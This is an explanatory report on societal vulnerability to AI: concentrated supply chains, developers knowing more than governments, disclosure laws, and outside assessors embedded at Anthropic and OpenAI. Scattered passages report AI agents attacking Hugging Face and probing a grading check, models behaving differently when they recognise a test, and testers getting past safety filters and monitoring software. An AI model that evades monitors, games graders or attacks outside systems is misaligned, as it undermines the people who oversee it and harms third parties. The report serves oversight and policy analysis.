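# Societal vulnerabilities of AI: knowledge asymmetry, power centralisation and cascading failures

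## What makes a society vulnerable to AI

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails or someone misuses it, the harm depends partly on the system and partly on the society around it. It matters whether anyone notices the problem in time, whether users can do the work another way, and whether the damage spreads. Three conditions make greater harm more likely. AI developers know far more about their systems than governments and citizens do. A few firms control the most capable models and the computing power behind them. Many organisations also depend on the same systems or on one another, so a failure can affect all of them at once or spread from one to the next.

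Researchers have paid more attention to societies' own vulnerability to AI as the limits of prevention have become clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write, concludes that safety measures will probably fail to stop some incidents, and that societies need ways to absorb and recover from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, now gives "societal resilience" its own heading, alongside the assessment, development and control of AI systems.

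### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is enough to rank risks, so a huge volcanic eruption that geologists think very unlikely may rank below a moderate one that they expect soon. But it is less helpful for deciding what to do about either eruption. Disaster researchers therefore often split a risk into three components, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies the same split to AI.

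The hazard is the event or process that can do harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure covers the people, buildings and other assets the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them if it reached them, which for a volcano depends on evacuation plans, shelters, and stores of food and water. There is a risk only when all three are present, so an eruption on an empty island poses none. Some disaster researchers add a fourth component, capacity, which is the skills and resources a community has for managing a disaster, but it is more common to count capacity as part of vulnerability.

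Hazard, exposure and vulnerability matter to different degrees in different AI systems. With a program that detects skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, since a wrong diagnosis can kill. The software that picks videos on a large platform does little harm to any one person, but nearly every user is exposed to it. A social robot in a care home or school reaches few people, and its typical error is a breach of manners, so the main concern is the vulnerability of its users, who are old or very young.

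Hazard, exposure and vulnerability also call for different remedies. Banning asbestos removes a hazard, closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure, and antivirus software makes a computer's owner less vulnerable. Hazards are harder to remove when AI can do many kinds of task, because nobody can list all its uses and misuses in advance, and Zanotti and colleagues accept that one cannot reduce a hazard one has not specified. They suggest limiting the number of users at first, but concede that some risks may appear only once a whole society uses a system. Reducing vulnerability depends less on identifying hazards in advance. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can do so whatever disabled its software. However, definitions of vulnerability vary, and Zanotti and colleagues provide no scale for measuring it.

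An invented example shows how much the third component can matter. In each of two countries, 60 hospitals use the same AI model to compile patients' medication lists. Each hospital produces 500 lists a day, for a total of 30,000 per country. The developer then issues a faulty update that makes the model leave a drug off one list in every hundred, so each country now gets 300 wrong lists a day. The hazard and the exposure are the same in both countries.

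In the first country, pharmacists still compare the lists with the original records and catch nine errors in ten. The developer has to announce its updates, so the hospitals suspect the update at once and switch within a day to a second model they had already tested. About 30 wrong lists get through. Hospitals in the second country have dropped the pharmacists' check, nobody told them about the update, and they have no other supplier. They take ten days to trace the fault and work around it, and 3,000 wrong lists get through.

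The second country does a hundred times worse because it has two weaknesses, each of which multiplies the number of wrong lists by ten. With only one of them, it would have had 300 wrong lists. But the first country's safety requires checking lists by hand, which is some of the work the model was supposed to save, and paying for a tested second supplier even in years when nothing goes wrong.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood of rare accidents. In one step, the assessor holds all factors but one fixed and works out which harms become possible if that factor rises as far as it plausibly can. The factor can be a skill of the AI system or a feature of the society, such as how well people share and check knowledge. Applying this step to society, Wisakanto and colleagues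 argue that a moderate rise in vulnerability could suddenly let existing AI systems do large-scale damage, even without any technical advance. Their argument rests on scenarios rather than measurements, but it identifies a gap in tests that examine only the model, which would miss such a change in society.

### From chips to users

A hospital that depends on an AI product also depends on a chain of suppliers it may never deal with. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) describes five layers in this chain, all of which come before the users.

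| Layer | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that perform a great many calculations at once | Nvidia's graphics processing units |
| Cloud | Data centres in which developers train, store and run models | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Data | Text, images, audio and video for training | Public web pages, a platform's own user data |
| Models | Trained systems that other firms can adapt to many uses | The models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
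| Applications | The products that people actually open | ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot |

An AI application stops working if its model fails, and the model fails if the cloud service it runs on goes down. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) shows that few firms compete in some of these layers, and that the largest American and Chinese companies work in most or all of them. Users see little of these dependencies. Two rival medical products can run on the same model, and two rival models can run in the same data centre. The second supplier in the hospital example is therefore a fallback only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed.

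Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are good. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task and on which other products are built. The AI Act defines it similarly and calls a company that puts such a model into its own product a "downstream provider".

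A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In early 2026, Frost and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier developers mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can change or withdraw a model for every customer on the same day.

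Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. Open-weight models make a society more vulnerable in some ways and less in others. The publisher cannot recall a released model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily, so misuse is harder to prevent or trace. But a hospital that has its own copy and the computers to run it can keep using the model even if the publisher goes bankrupt.

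An AI agent is a model that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to follow it, but an agent with access to a hospital's ordering system may cancel a prescription before anyone reads its reasoning.

### The three conditions

Knowledge asymmetry exists when one party to a decision has much more relevant knowledge than the others. In the example, the developer knew about the update and the second country's hospitals did not. Asymmetry is different from ignorance that everybody shares. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information, but nobody, including developers, understands the inner workings of models well. Disclosure can reduce the asymmetry, but only research can reduce the shared ignorance, because a law can't force a company to publish what it doesn't know.

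Power centralisation means that a few people or organisations gain economic or political control over AI, or through it. Control over AI includes setting its price, its terms of use and when it is updated. A government or company gains control through AI when it uses the technology to watch, persuade or replace people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits as one risk. But power can be centralised even when benefits are shared fairly, since a single supplier could charge everyone very little and still be able to cut anyone off.

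Users are most directly affected by substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply they can replace a supplier that fails or withdraws. The number of suppliers is a poor guide to this, since a hospital with ten models to choose from may still need six months to test and install a new one.

The third condition, that failures strike many systems at once or spread through them, covers two mechanisms. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. The 60 hospitals all had failures on the same night, but none caused another's. In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes failures in others, which cause still more. Suppose some of the hospitals stop admitting patients while they sort out their lists. Ambulances go on to the next town, where a hospital that has never used AI fills up and starts turning people away too. *Lessons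 from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives an example outside medicine, in which a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts.

When two linked systems both fail, the failure cascaded from the first to the second if the second would have kept running without the link. If it would have failed anyway, the two failures had a common cause.

Common-cause failures and cascades need different remedies. Variety protects against common causes. If half of the hospitals had used an unrelated model, that half would have been fine. Slack and separation help against a cascade, such as spare beds in the next town or a power station that can restart without the internet. Variety alone would not have kept the next town's hospital from filling up, because that hospital already used no AI.

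The mechanisms can also combine. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, finds that technical homogenisation, the spread of the same technology everywhere, makes cascades worse. This is probably because a shared flaw can start many cascades at once, leaving places that might have helped one another all in difficulty.

The three conditions affect different parts of the hazard, exposure and vulnerability framework. Knowledge asymmetry mostly raises vulnerability, because people who lack information respond late. Power centralisation raises exposure when more users rely on one supplier, and vulnerability when those users have no alternative. Cascading failures extend exposure to people who never chose to use AI.

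### Systemic risk in research and law

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) is the widest survey of where these conditions appear in academic writing. It reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,452 unique results in three databases. It identifies 13 categories of large-scale risk, including harm to democracy, the economy and security, and 50 sources that contribute to such risks.

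Of the three conditions, only power centralisation has its own category, called "power". It also appears among the sources, as dependency on providers and winner-take-all dynamics. The material on joint failures is all in the list of sources. It includes algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, and interconnected networks, where one fault can set off others.

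Knowledge asymmetry matches the list by Uuk and colleagues less closely. They name knowledge gaps as a key source of systemic risk, meaning that AI is so complex that people struggle to demonstrate a harm or trace its cause. This is closer to shared ignorance than to asymmetry, and none of the 50 entries describes developers knowing more than governments do.

The review maps what academics discuss, so it cannot show that any of the risks is real. It takes no position on their plausibility, is based on a quick reading of the papers for this first version, and includes many that had not passed peer review. According to the review, most systemic risks build up gradually, more like climate change than like an accident. A society might lose its pharmacists' checks in the same way, over successive budgets, with no incident to mark the change.

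"Systemic risk" has several meanings. In finance, it is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just some of its members. The AI Act uses the term more broadly, for a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The damage must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Cascades are only one of the examples in *Recital 110*, which lists a chain reaction that could affect an entire city alongside major accidents, help with weapons development and the spread of false content.

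Models fall under this heading mainly because of their capability. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model that has an equivalent impact. Training operations are easy to count, but they are a property of the model, so the count is the same for both countries in the hospital example, which used the same model. The Commission acknowledges part of this difficulty in its guidance, where it notes that models below the frontier may pose systemic risks through their reach and that the set of models that count may change with "societal adaptation" to the technology.

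The three conditions are grouped here for analysis, but each has its own research tradition. Economists have studied unequal information for decades, in markets such as insurance where one side of a contract knows more than the other. Competition economists study centralisation through fixed costs and economies of scale, and political scientists study how states check power. Reliability engineers and complexity scientists study joint failures, in fields that developed around power grids, nuclear plants and ecosystems. These traditions also accept different kinds of evidence. An economist may want market data where an engineer will work from a model of an accident that has never happened.

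## What AI developers know that governments do not

The hospitals in the second country suffered because nobody told them about an update to a model they already used. A government can be worse off, because it may not know that a model exists. Frontier developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, and they never release some of them. This practice is called internal deployment.

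*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about unreleased models that developers use internally. A developer can tell how these models score on tests of research skill, which tasks they do, and whether they work for minutes or days without human direction. It can also tell what share of changes to its training process a human expert checks, whether testers have fooled the software that monitors the models, and which incidents its staff have reported. Governments see little of this unless the company volunteers it or a law requires a summary.

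Testing a developer's public product is a poor substitute for testing the systems it uses internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal systems can also have permissions that no customer gets, such as permission to launch training runs or edit the company's code.

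The pace of progress is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at the model called Mythos. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Companies do publish some internal figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports for the first time that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but Anthropic chose which figure to publish and when.

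### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Unequal knowledge can do damage even if nobody lies. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to describe one way this happens, now called adverse selection. Buyers can't tell which cars are good, so they won't pay extra for them, and the sellers of good cars leave the market.

Suppose a careful AI product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 45. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, and buyer and maker would share a gain of 20 on each careful product and 15 on each careless one. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average value. When half the products are careful, that is 80, so careful makers just cover their costs while careless makers earn 35 per sale. If the careful share falls to 45%, buyers pay only 78, and careful makers leave because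 they lose 2 on every sale. Only careless products remain, selling for 60, although buyers would have paid enough to keep the careful makers in business if they could have identified their products.

Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly tell how thoroughly its developer tested it for rare, dangerous failures. Competition may therefore reward capability and penalise spending on safety. The problem is worse for AI than for used cars, because the buyer of a bad car bears most of the loss, whereas an AI failure can hurt people who bought nothing. Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay to protect them.

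The other mechanism is moral hazard, which arises when someone can take less care unnoticed and others bear part of the harm. A maker whom buyers trust can sell at 100, quietly drop the tests and save 35 per product. Likewise, a developer that uses a poorly tested model internally gets all the benefit of faster research, while outsiders would bear much of the damage if the model helped someone attack them.

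Reputation can stop this if buyers find out quickly and the maker wants to keep selling. The trusted maker earns 20 per sale by being careful. If it cheats, it earns 55 per sale until buyers notice, and 15 after that, because they will then pay only 60. If buyers notice after one sale, the maker gains 35 once and loses 5 on each later sale, so seven later sales cancel the gain. If they notice after ten sales, it takes 70 later sales to cancel the gain, so reputation is weakest against failures that buyers rarely see.

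Liability makes the maker pay for the harm. If cheating saves the maker 35 per sale and courts award 40 in lost value to each deceived buyer who wins a case, cheating is unprofitable only when more than seven in eight deceived buyers win. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

Certification addresses adverse selection because an inspector who can tell the products apart lets the careful maker charge 100 again. The maker can then afford to pay up to 20 per product for the certificate. But a single inspection doesn't prevent moral hazard, since the maker can cut its tests the next day. The inspector has to come back, be able to measure safety, and not depend on the maker's goodwill.

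Customer pressure, liability and certification all work poorly on a model that stays inside the company. The model has no customers who could stop buying it, people cannot sue over accidents they never hear about, and a certificate required only before a sale comes after the company has already started using the model.

### The circular problem of internal deployment

A regulator normally has to establish that the law covers what a company is doing before it can demand the company's records. For AI, that can depend on how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator therefore needs jurisdiction to demand the facts that would establish its jurisdiction.

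Regulators can learn about a public AI product without relying on its developer, because users complain, researchers run tests, and journalists and competitors pay attention. An internal model produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper's clearest example of this problem is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials would first have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the rules for years without detection unless it released the model or an employee spoke up.

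New York requires large frontier developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to ask about internal models, but not which models those companies have. Registration adds little for the best-known developers, since any regulator can guess that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models. It would matter more for a company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing.

Developers also update internal models without issuing the fixed versions that customers expect. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, yet the company has no duty to update its assessment if it classes each change as minor. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require would eventually cover the system, but would not include the underlying test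 data.

Regulators of other dangerous industries get information earlier than AI regulators do. Nuclear inspectors work on site in American power stations with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before and during testing. Kwon and Casper attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of separating AI research from use. A model that helps to build its successor is in use and part of research at the same time.

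### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn when a company agrees to open its records. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development.

METR worked on its evaluation of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), and METR neither asked for nor received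 the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

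| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not larger questions such as which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look bigger. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size, and METR was unsure how far gains on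 tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that AI help had led people to try far more ideas, because each idea had previously taken a day or two to implement. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

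Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see the analysis behind that conclusion.

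Anthropic said it withheld the details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". This argument has some merit, since publishing a method for faster research would spread the acceleration that worries METR. Any company would also want to keep such details from its competitors, so Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial one. Neither obviously justifies withholding the evidence from a government that promises to keep it secret.

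Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The circular problem did not arise in this case, because the committee knew which document it wanted and who held it, but the company still refused.

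### Why "less than two" was misleading

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Progress just under twice that rate would therefore not cross the threshold.

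In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was slightly below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

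The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, including the real chance that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

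METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this risk, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, readers also had no access to much of the other evidence, because it came from internal tests and monitoring.

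### Governments' dependence on industry

Governments have some technical expertise. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. The testers were clearly competent, but they could do this work only because the companies gave them access.

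Governments also draw on outside bodies that need the same permission from developers. One of these, METR, assists the European AI Office, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety. It depends on developers for access and for free use of their models. For its first report on risks across the frontier companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

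Anthropic had even more control over an October review of another part of its August risk report. It could veto publication altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to terms that let METR publish without a veto. Even so, METR acknowledged in November that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. An inspector in that position is less independent than the certifier who would cure adverse selection.

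Assessors and developers also compete for the same people. During its work at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. This is a single case, and METR handled it openly, but a government department that wants staff who can read a developer's training data has to recruit from the same small pool.

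### What developers do not know either

A government with access to everything in Anthropic's files would still have large gaps in its knowledge. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with those people reveals less about how much better the next model is. Anthropic's benchmarks have a similar problem, because its models already get most of the answers right on a growing number of them.

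Even a known number can be hard to interpret. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that these figures can be compatible. Better models come from more training compute and from better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Kwa, also at METR, built a separate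 model of Anthropic's productivity figures and noted that colleagues disagreed with both its assumptions and its conclusion.

METR's visit, however, changed some outsiders' forecasts substantially, which would be unlikely if both sides had been equally ignorant. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". The forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, the whole group thought this likely to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Whether or not the new forecast proves right, Anthropic held information that led experts to bring forward their most important estimate by more than a year.

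Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. Six weeks earlier, the document that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. If so, outsiders also lacked a reason to believe the companies. A developer may exaggerate its progress to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and a reader who can't check the claim will discount it either way. The buyer in the adverse selection example has the same problem, because careful and careless makers can both print "careful" on the box.

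There are things that neither developers nor governments know, partly because developers decide which questions to investigate. A company that must report its test results has a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it. Outsiders also sometimes discover things that the developer did not know. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

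## Disclosure laws and outside inspection

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers report some of what they know about risk. The developers write the reports themselves, and officials have limited ability to check them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside assessors work inside their companies under voluntary agreements.

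### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state a confidential summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

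New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. It requires similar frameworks and summaries, adds a registration requirement, and gives companies less time to report an incident.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to tell downstream companies what they need to know to use it. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

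| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential quarterly summary | Confidential quarterly summary | None specifically; a model report covers it once the model is on the market |
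| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

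For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while the largest California fine would be $1 million per violation. California also defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

Of the three laws, only California's was enforceable throughout 2026. Both state laws also face federal pressure, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

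Kwon and Casper find that neither state law provides for independent verification of what companies report. Both laws set duties for models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

The EU rules are less explicit than the state laws about models used only within a company. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, exempting only those built solely for scientific research and development. But the code's detailed model report isn't due until a model goes on the market, so before then the main document about an internal model is the company's general safety framework.

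### What the reports leave out

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers disclose four kinds of information about internal models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Existing laws cover governance and mitigations best. SB 53 requires companies to explain in their public frameworks how they manage the risk that an internal model gets around its overseers, and how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively. The EU code includes a similar commitment on governance. But a company can meet these requirements without disclosing how many employees can use its best model, which uses the company forbids, or whether its own testers fooled its monitoring software.

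Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose more about capabilities than the state laws require: benchmark scores, an account of how internal models differ from public ones, and the share of the company's internal computing used to run the internal models. Under the state laws, a company can report that the risk is low without giving any benchmark scores.

The EU code requires a company to describe how it has used a model, including in developing other models. No law requires companies to report the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which may be the most informative figure on the list. If that share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, officials would know that people were losing track of how the company builds its models, whatever the company had promised in its framework.

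Charnock and colleagues would make that figure one of four reporting priorities, along with the main differences from public models, the safeguards in place, and the behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if use of the internal models changes significantly. They do not settle on a definition of "significantly", but discuss a proposed test of whether the change invalidates the company's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough. This test would trigger an early report if a model became much more capable between scheduled reports, provided the company noticed and admitted that its old argument no longer held.

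### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor inside the company can follow up on what they find, whereas a written report covers only the questions someone thought to ask. OpenAI hosted a small trial of this kind of inspection after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how three investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for six days to answer seven agreed questions. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents had been gathering information about a grading check that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators said it had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

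Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of the finished model also miss weaknesses in the company's own procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo studies whether models work covertly against their developers and now sells the same kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

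In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

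Anthropic has given six METR staff company equipment, desks, and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing, though METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

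OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* divides the work among four organisations. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

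The nonprofit Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and OpenAI approves each person beforehand. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. It can request more access during the pilot and will publish any requests OpenAI refuses. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

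OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind it. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

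Critics quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) said that this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept its promise.

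### Who pays, and who can end the visit

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and METR took no payment for its October assessment of Anthropic. But Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. An assessor paid from a common fund would not lose a client by reporting problems. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

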